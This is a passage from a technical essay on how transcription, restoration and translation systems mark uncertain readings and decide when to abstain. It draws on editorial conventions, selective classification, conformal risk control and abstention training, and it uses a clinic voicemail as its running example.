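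Disagreement has an advantage over a probability because it supplies a second reading. Pisets prints both readings in braces. In a sample from a lecture about an old Russian letter, the greeting comes from "{Kliment|element}", and any reader can see that the name is right. "Fifty or fifteen (unclear)" for the muffled dose is the same kind of output.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, first tested whether the word confidence scores of nine speech recognisers could identify errors in transcripts of 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, 41% to 55% of the words marked as likely errors were wrong, and the marks caught 36% to 64% of the wrong words. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after seeing which words were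 wrong.

They then asked 36 German speakers to correct three transcripts while the recording played. Participants removed 47% of the errors when no words were underlined, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. These differences are well within chance. With the sparser underlining, participants changed underlined words more often than other words, but this may only be because more of the underlined words were wrong. Participants couldn't replay the audio, so the result probably applies better to live captions than to situations where the reader can check a marked word, such as when a patient can ring the clinic about a dose.

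### How editors mark damaged texts

The lecturer in the Pisets sample tells the audience they needn't write out all the brackets for partly visible letters, because the reading is secure in the end. Editors of Greek and Latin texts have shared a set of such marks since a 1931 meeting at the University of Leiden. The main Leiden conventions are below, with English examples.

| Mark | What it tells the reader | Example |
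|---|---|---|
| Dot under a letter | Traces survive, but they would be ambiguous without context | ạfter |
| Letters in square brackets | The letters are lost, and the editor has restored them | [after] |
| Dots in square brackets | Letters are lost and not restored, one dot for each | [.....] |
| Empty square brackets | An unknown number of letters is lost | [ ] |
| Letters in round brackets | The editor has written out an abbreviation | tab(lets) |

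A question mark, as in "after (?)", shows that a word is uncertain, but the Leiden marks also show why. Editors dot a letter they read partly from visible ink and bracket one they inferred entirely. In a transcript of the clinic's message, "ạfter" could similarly mean that the system detected a faint word, and "[after]" that it detected only a cough and filled in what clinics usually say. A patient would have good reason to trust "ạfter" more.

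The brackets don't show how sure the editor is. A near-certain stock phrase looks the same as a bold conjecture, so a reader who needs to tell them apart has to look for the editor's reasons.

Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026), in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, counted how often professional editors guessed and how often they abstained at 6,231 damaged places in 1,184 Latin notarial documents from medieval Bologna. The editors restored the text in about 50% of these places and marked the restoration. In another 43%, they left a gap and estimated how many letters were missing, and in the remaining 7%, they recorded only that there was damage. The median length was 6 characters for restorations and 9 for gaps with an estimated length. The editors' coverage was therefore about half, but nobody can measure their precision because the original words are gone.

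### Whether a model notices the damage

A transcription model can use these marks only if it can distinguish characters it has read from those it has guessed. Borkar and Smith (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this by whiting out a patch in images of handwritten English lines. The recogniser TrOCR restored 5.6% of the hidden characters after training on intact lines, but 65.85% after training on damaged copies as well. This improvement made it more important to know when the model had filled a gap.

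Borkar and Smith tried to identify damaged lines from the lowest token probability in each transcript. The method classified 396 intact and 201 damaged lines correctly, an accuracy of 53.25% over all lines. If the two kinds were equally common, as the design suggests, random guessing would have been about 50% accurate, and the method caught only about 36% of the damaged lines.

It seemed to do much better at finding lines with other transcription errors, with an accuracy of 84.12%. But the published counts imply a test set of about 1,121 lines, at least 907 of which contained errors, so flagging every line would have scored at least 81%.

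The result for gaps was weak because, as with the appointment hidden by a cough, the probability didn't show whether the evidence was there. In the line "round a doll's house", the model filled in the damaged word "house" correctly and with a high probability, because the other words made it easy to guess. It gave lower probabilities to fully visible words that it had misread. Borkar and Smith also tried a measure of which parts of the image the model attended to, but it added nothing. They checked only one of the many components that could carry this information.

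Borkar and Smith then tried to teach TrOCR the Leiden brackets directly. They bracketed the hidden characters in the training transcripts for 15% of the damaged lines and gave those examples extra weight. The model learned to print brackets but not where to put them. For a line that should have read "round a doll's h[o]use", it wrote "round a [] doll's house", which marks a gap where there is none and presents the restored word as if it were legible. They suggest that more bracketed examples, or brackets around whole tokens, might help.

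Newer models that handle both images and text have the same weakness. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text to see whether models would transcribe the text as shown. All five models tested strayed further from the displayed text than either of two traditional recognisers. Remedies applied while the model was running often helped in one language and hurt in the other. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that good scores on clean modern pages may partly reflect skill at predicting language, which may become a liability on badly degraded pages.

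### How often restorations are right

Most restoration models are given the location of a gap and suggest the missing text. Zhang and colleagues tested several on artificial gaps in the Bologna documents, where the original text was known. The table gives the best result for each setting. Short gaps have up to seven characters.

| | Short gaps | Long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion right, length known | 72% | 29% |
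| Right answer in the top ten, length known | 87% | 35% |
| First suggestion right, length unknown | 42% | 18% |
| Right answer in the top ten, length unknown | 69% | 26% |

Knowing the length of a gap helps a great deal in filling it, so an editor who writes "[.....]" instead of "[ ]" gives readers useful evidence even without restoring a letter. A transcript could similarly give the duration of a cough, as in "[inaudible, half a second]". For long gaps, a list of ten suggestions still leaves out the right answer about two times in three.

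Results for Greek depend just as much on the test. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, describe a model that works letter by letter. Its first suggestion was right for 74.5% of gaps of one to ten characters in inscriptions, compared with 63.0% for Ithaca and 64.0% for Aeneas, two earlier systems from Google DeepMind. On six inscriptions edited after all the systems' training data was collected, the model's accuracy was 64.4%, and on two recently published papyri it was 56.7%. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that these gaps are artificial and of known length, so nobody should expect the same accuracy on any given damaged document.

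McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026), in *Apollo Restore*, built a larger model that doesn't need to know the length of a gap. They tested it on everyday documents on papyrus, such as letters and receipts, giving equal weight to each gap length from 1 to 20 characters. The model's first suggestion was right 43.2% of the time when it was given the exact length and 33.2% when it wasn't.

On real gaps, where the only standard is a modern editor's proposal, the model's first suggestion matched the editor 63.0% of the time. That rate is probably higher because editors fill the gaps they find easiest. McGovern and colleagues note that published restorations are overwhelmingly one to three characters long. The figure therefore measures performance on the gaps that experts chose to fill, and it may be a poor guide to performance on the ones they left open.

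A model's reading can differ from the editor's without being wrong. McGovern and colleagues showed experts the cases where the model and the published edition disagreed, without saying which was which. For everyday papyri, the experts judged the model's reading at least as good in 36.7% of cases and better in 16.0%. Counting every disagreement as an error would therefore overstate the model's risk. But when two readings are about equally good, printing only one hides the doubt, so it may be better to show an editor both.

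Cullhed and Thörn Cleland worry more about a fluent restoration than a wrong one, because other scholars may adopt it without an independent argument and later cite it as if it rested on evidence. McGovern and colleagues say users should label such readings as machine-proposed. In the Leiden system, brackets mark supplied letters but don't show whether a papyrologist or a model supplied them.

### A tool that abstains and a model that always answers

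Cullhed and Thörn Cleland also compare abstaining with guessing. Greek spelling doesn't show whether alpha, iota and upsilon stand for long or short vowels, although the length can change a word's meaning and affects a poem's metre. Their earlier rule-based tool, described in *Automatic Annotation of Ancient Greek Vowel Length* (Thörn Cleland and Cullhed, 2026), looks words up in dictionaries and scanned verse, and applies the laws of Greek accents and endings. When these don't settle the length, it usually leaves the vowel unmarked, whereas Stoicheia marks every vowel.

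Both systems were scored on the same 1,916 hand-marked vowels. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the Stoicheia paper.

| | Marked | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 1,147 | 1,103 | 44 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Stoicheia | 1,916 | 1,789 | 127 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Stoicheia gets 686 more vowels right and 83 more wrong. If a gap costs nothing, it is the better choice as long as an error does less than about 8.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good (686/83). Any cost for gaps raises that limit. For a student reading Greek aloud, an error is surely less serious than that. (The tool's own paper gives it a coverage of 69.5% on this benchmark and a precision of 96.0%, which would lower the limit to about 7.)

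Many of the tool's gaps were also easy to fill. Calling every unmarked vowel short, which is the more common length, would be right about 79% of the time. Thörn Cleland and Cullhed trained a very small model on the tool's output, ignoring the unmarked vowels instead of counting them as short. The model marked 99.7% of the vowels, with a precision of 92.3%. They caution that it will have picked up any systematic mistakes in the tool's rules. Stoicheia learned partly from the same output, so agreement between the two systems is weaker evidence than if they had learned independently.

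Cullhed and Thörn Cleland acknowledge their model's main drawback: "We always answer, and we do not say how sure we are." They add that such a model is more useful than an abstaining one only if an editor can tell which answers to trust. This condition is stricter than the calculation above, by which Stoicheia is more useful even to a reader who can't tell. But it fits an editor who has to vouch for every vowel. The rule-based tool leaves that editor 44 hidden errors and 769 blanks that show where work is needed, while Stoicheia leaves 127 hidden errors.

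The model chooses between long and short by scoring both, so it should be possible to turn those scores into a measure of confidence and test it. Withholding the 769 vowels with the lowest confidence would give Stoicheia the same coverage as the rule-based tool. To match the tool's precision, the withheld vowels would have to include at least 83 of Stoicheia's 127 errors, whereas 769 vowels chosen at random would include about 51.

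## Thresholds set after training and models trained to abstain

Withholding the vowel lengths Stoicheia is least confident about would show how a threshold performs on 1,916 vowels whose lengths are known. But an editor starting on a new text needs to know how often the lengths that pass the threshold will be wrong in that text. If ordinary software outside the model applies the threshold to finished outputs, examples with known answers can give an upper limit on that error rate. The model itself can instead be trained to abstain, which changes its answers as well as when it gives them.

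### An upper limit on risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the limit from held-out data, meaning examples with known answers that played no part in training the model. Suppose a developer fixes the threshold in advance, runs the system on held-out recordings and finds k errors among the m segments it releases. If the true risk were b, the chance of finding k or fewer errors would be

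Σ (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to k

The upper limit is the value of b at which the chance that a system with true risk b would make so few errors drops to δ, the acceptable chance that the limit is wrong. If none of the m released segments contains an error, the equation is (1 − b)^m = δ. For 300 released segments and δ = 0.05, b is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.01. A system with a true risk above 1% would release 300 segments without an error less than 5% of the time.

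| Errors among 300 released segments | Observed risk | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Only released segments count, so a system with coverage of 0.3 needs about 1,000 labelled segments to get 300 that count. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because the calculation uses actual errors. If the score ranks guesses badly, the limit is still valid, but no threshold will give both a low limit and useful coverage.

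The calculation assumes that the segments are independent, and segments from one recording usually aren't. If each group of five neighbouring segments were either all right or all wrong, 300 segments would amount to only 60 independent tests, and the limit would be 4.9% instead of 1%. Taking a few segments from each of many recordings is therefore safer than taking 300 from one.

### Choosing the threshold on the same data

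The limit of 1% no longer holds if the developer tried several thresholds on the held-out segments and kept the best, because each attempt was another chance for a threshold to look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by limiting the number of attempts and making each one stricter. Their procedure sorts the m held-out examples by confidence and tries the middle example's confidence as the threshold. If the upper limit on the risk is below the target, the procedure lowers the threshold to release more translations, and otherwise it raises the threshold. It halves the range each time, so it takes log₂ m steps, rounded up. Each step uses δ divided by the number of steps, which keeps the chance that any of the limits is wrong below δ.

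With 1,000 held-out segments there are ten steps, and each uses a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05. An error-free run of 300 segments then gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the error rate, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 528 error-free segments instead of 299. A developer can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of recordings and calculating the limit on another, but then has to label both.

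The method worked well on images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier had an error rate of about 6.5%. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% on answered images, with 99.9% confidence, using about 5,000 held-out images. The system answered for 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Instead of limiting the risk of one particular system with high confidence, a developer can limit the expected loss on the next input. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a general method. For a system that releases or withholds segments, it has four steps:

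1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises when the threshold does. For example, the loss can be 1 if the system releases a segment and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable expected loss.
3. For each possible threshold, add up the losses on the n held-out segments, add 1, and divide by n + 1.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is no higher than α.

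Adding 1 in the third step treats the next segment as an error. With 199 held-out segments and α = 0.05, the system can release at most nine errors, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05.

Roughly, the method works because the next segment is interchangeable with the held-out ones. The average loss over all 200 segments, including the new one, would be at most 0.05 even if the new one were wrong. The new segment is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its expected loss is also at most 0.05.

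This limits the share of all segments that are both released and wrong, whereas risk is the share of released segments that are wrong. If the system releases 60 of the 199 segments and gets nine wrong, it meets the 5% limit, although 15% of the segments the reader sees are wrong.

Using risk itself in the third step doesn't work, because risk can rise with the threshold. In the ten-segment example, it rose from 0.17 to 0.25 when the system released four segments instead of six. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can then miss its limit by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adds a correction that depends on how far the chosen threshold would move if one held-out example were missing. A score that ranks well should keep this movement small. In a test with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated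 correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below the target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. No one has yet proved that this way of estimating the correction is reliable.

The limit also holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average is taken over both the held-out data and the next input, but a developer has only one held-out set, which may produce a threshold whose expected loss is above the limit. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set α to 0.1 for a system that finds growths in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so it was probably above 0.1 in nearly half of them. A clinic that installs one system and uses it for years would do better with Geifman and El-Yaniv's kind of limit, which applies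 to that system with a stated confidence.

### When new recordings are noisier

Both methods assume that new segments resemble the held-out ones. Suppose 10% of the held-out segments are noisy and the rest are clean. At the chosen threshold, the system releases 90% of the clean segments, and 1% of those released are wrong. It also releases 50% of the noisy segments, and 20% of those released are wrong. The next table shows what happens as noisy segments become more common.

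| Share of segments that are noisy | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the held-out data) | 0.86 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 0.54 | 16.8% |

The system is no worse than before on either kind of segment, but in the last row its risk is eight times as high. Coverage falls too, so a developer who monitors only coverage might think the system was abstaining often enough. A larger held-out set wouldn't help, since it would only make the estimate of 2.1% more precise.

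Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper limit on the expected loss under any such change. The limit is α plus the sum of the statistical distances between each held-out example and the new input. With 300 held-out segments, a distance of 0.001 each adds 0.3, so the limit is unlikely to be useful for noisy recordings.

Their other suggestion, reweighting, is more practical. If noisy segments go from 10% to 50% of the input, each noisy segment in the held-out data should count nine times as much as a clean one. The developer can estimate these weights from new recordings without labelling them. But reweighting can't correct for a kind of noise that the held-out data lacks. It also assumes that the same sound is as likely as before to have the same meaning. If the clinic starts offering more Sunday appointments, a muffled day name is more often "Sunday", so "Monday" is wrong more often at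 the same noise level and confidence.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Another remedy is to set a threshold for each kind of input. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this on multiple-choice science questions, divided into easy, medium and hard according to the model's confidence. The held-out questions were split evenly among the three groups, but half of the test questions were hard. The thresholds were supposed to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of those released, and the table shows how often they failed.

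| Model | One threshold for all | One threshold per group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% of trials | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Basing the groups on a different model's confidence gave a similar result. A single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

The full method also sets thresholds for broader groups, as a fallback when an input fails the threshold for its own group. It divides δ by the number of groups so that all the limits hold at once. Even when the test questions had the same mix as the held-out ones, coverage for Qwen3-4B dropped from 84.9% to 47.8%, while risk dropped from 7.0% to 1.8%. A reader willing to accept a 10% risk would have lost over a third of the answers, even though the risk was already below that limit.

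Despite its name, the method uses the binomial limit from Geifman and El-Yaniv's work rather than the averaging rule. It tries up to 100 thresholds per group without correcting for the number of attempts. This may help explain why, with δ set to 5%, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials even when the mix hadn't changed. The paper attributes this to the small number of held-out questions, but the binomial limit already allows for that. Chance variation in the test questions probably also contributed.

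### What calibrating by noise level would repair

Speech segments can naturally be grouped by noise level. In the example with clean and noisy segments, the noisy ones would get their own, higher threshold, and the overall risk would stay within the limit however common they became. Separate thresholds would also avoid applying a correction learned in heavy noise to mild noise, which doubled the calibration error in Huo and colleagues' experiment.

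Each noise level needs its own labelled segments. To show with 95% confidence that risk is below 10%, a developer needs at least 29 released segments without an error. If five noise levels share the same δ, each level needs at least 44 such segments, or 459 for a limit of 1%. This minimum also mattered in the experiments on groups, when Llama-3.1-8B was moved to a new set of questions. With 25 labelled examples, no threshold could pass, so the system answered nothing. With 50 examples it answered 27.7% of the questions, and with 500 it answered 70.4%.

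Separate thresholds don't improve the confidence score, and Rabanser shows that calibration alone can't fix errors in ranking. At the loudest noise level Huo and colleagues tested, Whisper's confidence was less informative than giving every token the same score. A threshold set for that level would probably have to withhold nearly everything.

Noise level describes the damage to speech only crudely. A steady hiss and a second speaker can be equally loud but cause different errors, so a threshold set on one may fail on the other. A cough over one word hardly changes the noise level of a whole message, so the system would have to measure noise segment by segment, without a clean copy for comparison. If it mistook a noisy segment for a clean one, it would apply the lower threshold. Even if the limit on risk holds for noisy segments, it holds only on average, so the risk for muffled doses could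 be well above it.

### Few applications to translation

Few published studies apply these methods to translation. Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, used a related technique to predict a range for a translation's quality score instead of a single figure. The ranges were better than a simple baseline's on six language pairs, and the results confirmed that the method works best when new data resembles the held-out data. A system could use these ranges to abstain when the bottom of a translation's range is too low.

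*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) comes closer to selective prediction. It translates English instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen and when. The system screens each instruction before translating it, scores the result in two ways, and releases it only if the scores pass a threshold set by conformal risk control. The method maximises the share of instructions released while limiting what the paper calls joint risk, which appears to be the same kind of quantity as the share of segments that are both released and wrong. The paper also notes that conformal risk control does not provide the scores or protect against a change in the data.

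In translation into ordinary language, people also disagree about which outputs are right. Such disagreement could greatly reduce coverage. In the experiments on groups, reversing 5% of the right-or-wrong labels in the held-out data cut Qwen3-4B's coverage from 84.9% to 56.6%, and reversing 10% cut it to 8.5%. This makes sense, because with 10% of labels reversed even a perfect system would seem to have a risk of 10%. Human annotators of translations often disagree far more than that, so a developer would need to define errors narrowly, for example as a wrong dose or time.

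Changing the system also invalidates the threshold. With a new prompt for step-by-step reasoning and the old threshold, Qwen3-4B had a risk of 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold reduced the risk to 6.7%, with coverage of 36.0%. A clinic that replaced its speech recogniser would presumably also need a new threshold for its translations.

### Teaching a model to decline

A developer can also train the model itself to abstain by giving it examples of declining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes one approach, which runs the model on training questions and uses "I don't know" as the target answer for those it gets wrong. R-Tuning, the version that the paper tested, keeps the correct answer in every target and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, depending on whether the model had been right. The trained model therefore still gives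 an answer when it is unsure, but the paper counts "unsure" as an abstention. Huang and colleagues similarly trained Whisper to print placeholders where it had made mistakes.

These labels describe the model as it was before training. If the model learns some of the missing answers during training, the "unsure" labels for those answers become false. A developer who switches to another model has to collect the labels again.

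Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current answers. TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In the paper, the model writes five responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If four are wrong and one is an abstention, the average is −0.8, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If three are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.4, so it becomes less likely to abstain.

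With these rewards, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, so a model that maximised its reward would answer whenever p was above 0.5. This is Chow's rule with L = 1. If abstaining earns r instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + r)/2, so changing r should change how often the model answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Coverage on TriviaQA | Coverage on PopQA |
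|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 73.9% | 19.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 72.7% | 19.7% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 72.7% | 23.2% |

When the implied threshold tripled, coverage hardly changed on TriviaQA and rose on PopQA, although a higher threshold should lower coverage. Across three models and three sets of questions, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In a sweep over a wider range of rewards, the model answered nearly every question when abstaining scored the same as an error. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect.

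Che and colleagues (2026), whom the paper cites, attribute this partly to a vanishing training signal. If all five responses to a question are abstentions, for instance, they earn the same reward, so the rewards don't push the model back towards answering.

Each trained model therefore has one fixed coverage, which its developer can't choose precisely. A clinic could still calculate an upper limit on the model's risk from held-out data, and wouldn't need to correct for trying several thresholds, because there is no threshold to choose. But if the limit were too high, the clinic would have to retrain the model or add an outside filter. A filter can only withhold more answers, because when the model abstains there is no answer to release.

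### Training a speech model to register missing evidence

*Whisper-Aware LLM* trains a speech model to detect weaknesses in the sound itself. Whispered speech resembles noise because it lacks the regular vocal cord vibration that gives a voice its pitch. A recogniser sensitive enough to detect whispers is also more likely to mistake wind or machine hum for words.

The researchers added a small module to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. The module learned to predict the audio's pitch over time and to fill in hidden parts of the encoder's output, neither of which requires transcripts. Its error in predicting pitch is converted into a confidence score for each moment, and the decoder gives less attention to moments with low scores. The module also sends the decoder a summary of the whole signal before the decoder starts generating text.

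The researchers first trained the module alone, on speech and 1,000 hours of pure noise. They then connected it to the decoder, and finally fine-tuned the whole system. The training data in these two later stages included 200 hours of noise.

The system produced text for only 4.5% of noise-only files, far less often than the other recognisers. On a Chinese test of whispered speech, where a missed character counts as an error, it got 1.31% of characters wrong, against 3.98% for a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio without the module. This suggests that it didn't avoid false output just by writing less. The paper doesn't separately report how often the system produced no text for faint speech under heavy noise, where too much caution would be most likely to show.

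It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the module rather than from training on noise. The paper attributes most of the reduction in invented text to the summary of the signal, but its test of the separate parts measured only errors on whispered speech. In that test, the summary alone reduced the error rate to 1.84% and the attention scores alone reduced it to 3.45%. A comparison with a model trained on the same noise but without the module would settle the question.

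### Answering better or choosing better

A model trained to abstain may have a lower risk because it declines the right questions or because it has become better at answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two. Let r₀ be the original model's risk when it answers everything, and c the coverage at which the paper compares the methods. Then

risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

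G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model had got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and two methods each decline 30 questions, including 24 that the original model got wrong. G_dis is 0.8 for both. A threshold set after training leaves the answers unchanged, so 16 of the 70 released answers are wrong, a risk of 22.9%. If training the model to abstain also corrects eight of the released answers and makes three others wrong, 11 are wrong and the risk is 15.7%, although the trained model is no better at choosing what to decline.

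The paper found something close to this when it compared TruthRL with thresholds on three confidence scores and averaged the results over the nine combinations of models and questions.

| How the system chose what to decline | Share of declined questions originally answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| Threshold on average token log-probability | 59.5% |
| Threshold on the model's own verdict on its answer | 74.8% |
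| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

The published risks imply that declining questions at random would score about 55%, so average token probability was only slightly better than chance. Semantic entropy matched the trained model. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from its answers, with a net gain of about five corrected per 100 released.

The paper then trained the same models only to answer correctly, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and afterwards applied a threshold to a confidence score. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The next table gives the average risk at the coverage of each model trained to abstain. UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

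| Abstention training | Its risk | Original model with a threshold | Accuracy training, then a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (+1, 0, −1) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than putting a threshold on the untrained model. Thresholding's advantage over TruthRL is much less certain. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, accuracy training followed by a threshold had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That lead came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the difference was about five points. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The stronger argument for setting a threshold after training is that it achieves about the same risk and leaves coverage adjustable.

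Training for accuracy can damage the signals the threshold relies on. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination, but for Llama-3.1-8B it often made token probability, self-assessment and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who retrains a translator should therefore refit the confidence score as well as the threshold.

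### What carries over to translation

All of these comparisons used short factual questions that models with about seven or eight billion parameters answered from memory. Wrong answers to such questions usually come from missing knowledge, whereas a system translating noisy speech may handle both languages well and still make an error because a cough covered a word.

The method of comparison transfers best. Using it at matched coverage on the Whisper-Tiny model that Huang and colleagues trained to print placeholders would show how much of the improvement came from better choices about when to leave a gap and how much came from better recognition.

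The near-tie between semantic entropy and training may not hold for noisy speech, because samples can all contain the same word even when a cough hid what was said. The score therefore needs information from the audio, which a probe on the recogniser's encoder might provide. Aparin and colleagues could partly predict from the encoder's activity which clips without speech would produce text.

A threshold outside the model is also less suited to gaps within a sentence, because it can reject a word only after the decoder has written it and chosen the following words based on it. A model trained with placeholders can leave a gap and continue the sentence around it. Developers might train the translator to preserve gaps, but use a separate threshold to decide where to put them in the recogniser's transcript. They could then set different thresholds for a dose and for a remark about a party without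 retraining either model.

Training for accuracy first is riskier with damaged input than with factual questions. If the reward counts only right words, then when a cough hides a word, writing the likeliest one, such as "Monday", brings the highest average reward, so training strengthens the model's reliance on common phrases. TrOCR had a similar problem after Borkar and Smith trained it to restore damaged lines, since its token probabilities barely distinguished those lines from intact ones. A developer could reduce the problem by leaving inaudible words out of the accuracy reward.

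## What the system does after it declines

Someone still needs the missing words, whether a threshold or the model itself withheld them. The system can leave a gap, show two readings, try another model, ask the speaker to repeat themselves, or send the segment to a person. These options differ in cost and delay, and some can't repair certain kinds of damage.

### What to do with 150 flagged segments

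Suppose a recording has 1,000 segments and the system gets 100 of them wrong. A detector flags 150 segments, including 70 of the wrong ones. If the system withholds all 150, it releases 850, of which 30 are wrong, so the risk falls from 10% to 3.5%. It also withholds 80 correct segments, which is more than half of the 150.

The table scores six ways of handling the flagged segments. A right segment earns 1 point, an error loses 4, a gap loses 1, and each question or review costs 1. The other assumptions are:

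- The second model gets 90 of the 150 right.
- Showing two readings includes the right one for 120 segments. Such a pair earns half a point, and a pair without the right reading counts as an error.
- The speaker clears up 105 segments, and the other 45 stay as gaps.
- The human reviewer gets all 150 right.

| Flagged segments | Added delay | Right | Wrong | Gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
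| Release them anyway | None | 900 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Leave gaps | None | 820 | 30 | 150 | 550 |
| Use a second model | Seconds | 910 | 90 | 0 | 550 |
| Ask the speaker | Seconds per question | 925 | 30 | 45 | 610 |
| Show two readings | None | 820, plus 120 pairs | 60 | 0 | 640 |
| Send to a person | Minutes to days | 970 | 30 | 0 | 700 |

The ranking depends on these assumptions. Review is better than leaving gaps only if it deducts less than 2 points per segment, and asking is better only if a question deducts less than 1.4. The second model ties with leaving gaps because it is right 60% of the time, exactly the threshold the cost rule sets for these penalties.

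None of these options fixes the 30 errors that the detector missed. A reviewer would have to check about 28 released segments to find one of them, compared with about two flagged segments to find an error.

### Asking the speaker

The BOLT speech translator, which Bechet and colleagues later tried to improve by deleting words, asks questions about doubtful speech before translating it from English into Iraqi Arabic. Ayan, Mandal and colleagues (2013), in *Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?*, explain that earlier systems usually asked users to rephrase the whole sentence. This often failed, because users couldn't tell which part had caused the trouble. BOLT instead locates the doubtful words and chooses a question to suit the likely problem:

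- For an unfamiliar name, it plays back the user's own recording of the name and asks for the spelling.
- For another unfamiliar word, it asks for a different word or phrase.
- For words that sound alike, it offers the meanings, such as "patients" or "patience", and asks the user to choose.
- For a mispronounced word, it repeats the words before it, as in "collect some what?"

The system then has to fit the user's answer into the original sentence. In one example, the recogniser turned "hyperbaric" into "hyper bar ick", and the user answered "the high pressure chamber". The software matched "the" and "chamber" to the same words in the original and produced "where is the high pressure chamber". Favre, Rouvier and Bechet (2014) improved this step in *Reranked Aligners for Interactive Transcript Correction* by also matching words that sound alike or have similar meanings. Merging the answers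 cut the word error rate by a relative 30% on sentences with recognition errors.

Ayan and colleagues tested BOLT on 121 sentences, each chosen to contain one difficulty. In 88 of them (73%), the system ended with a transcript that had the right meaning. In the other 33, it either missed the problem or failed to resolve it. Among the 88, the translation of the difficult part was correct in 54, partly correct in 23 and wrong in 11. Asking for clarification therefore led to a fully correct translation of that part in only 45% of the 121 sentences.

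The gap between 73% and 45% arises because a speaker can clarify what they said but can't repair the translation. Kirchhoff, Tam and colleagues (2015) report in *Morphological Modeling for Machine Translation of English-Iraqi Arabic Spoken Dialogs* that some users complained about translation quality after live tests of a system of this kind. Wrong verb forms were a frequent problem in the logs of 30 conversations. For instance, the system translated "so we can secure the area to make sure no one gets hurt" with "you make sure" instead of "we make sure". Asking the speaker to clarify wouldn't have helped, because the English was already clear.

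### Why too many questions slow people down

Every sentence in the BOLT test contained a problem, so the test didn't measure how often the system interrupts people over sentences it has understood. Such a false alarm takes as long as a useful question and gains nothing. Even a useful question can take several turns. When a user mentioned Hawija Street, the system asked whether it had heard a name, waited for a yes, and then asked for the spelling, which the user gave as "harry adam william ike jim adam". The Iraqi listener had to wait through this whole exchange to hear the sentence.

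Ayan and colleagues tuned the error detector to limit false alarms. Compared with using word confidence alone, they could raise precision from 60% to 80% while losing only 10% of recall. This would cut the share of questions about correctly recognised words from four in ten to two in ten. Bechet and colleagues still found that the system asked too often. Ayan and colleagues measured whether the questions worked but not how long they took, so it is hard to say how much delay the false alarms caused.

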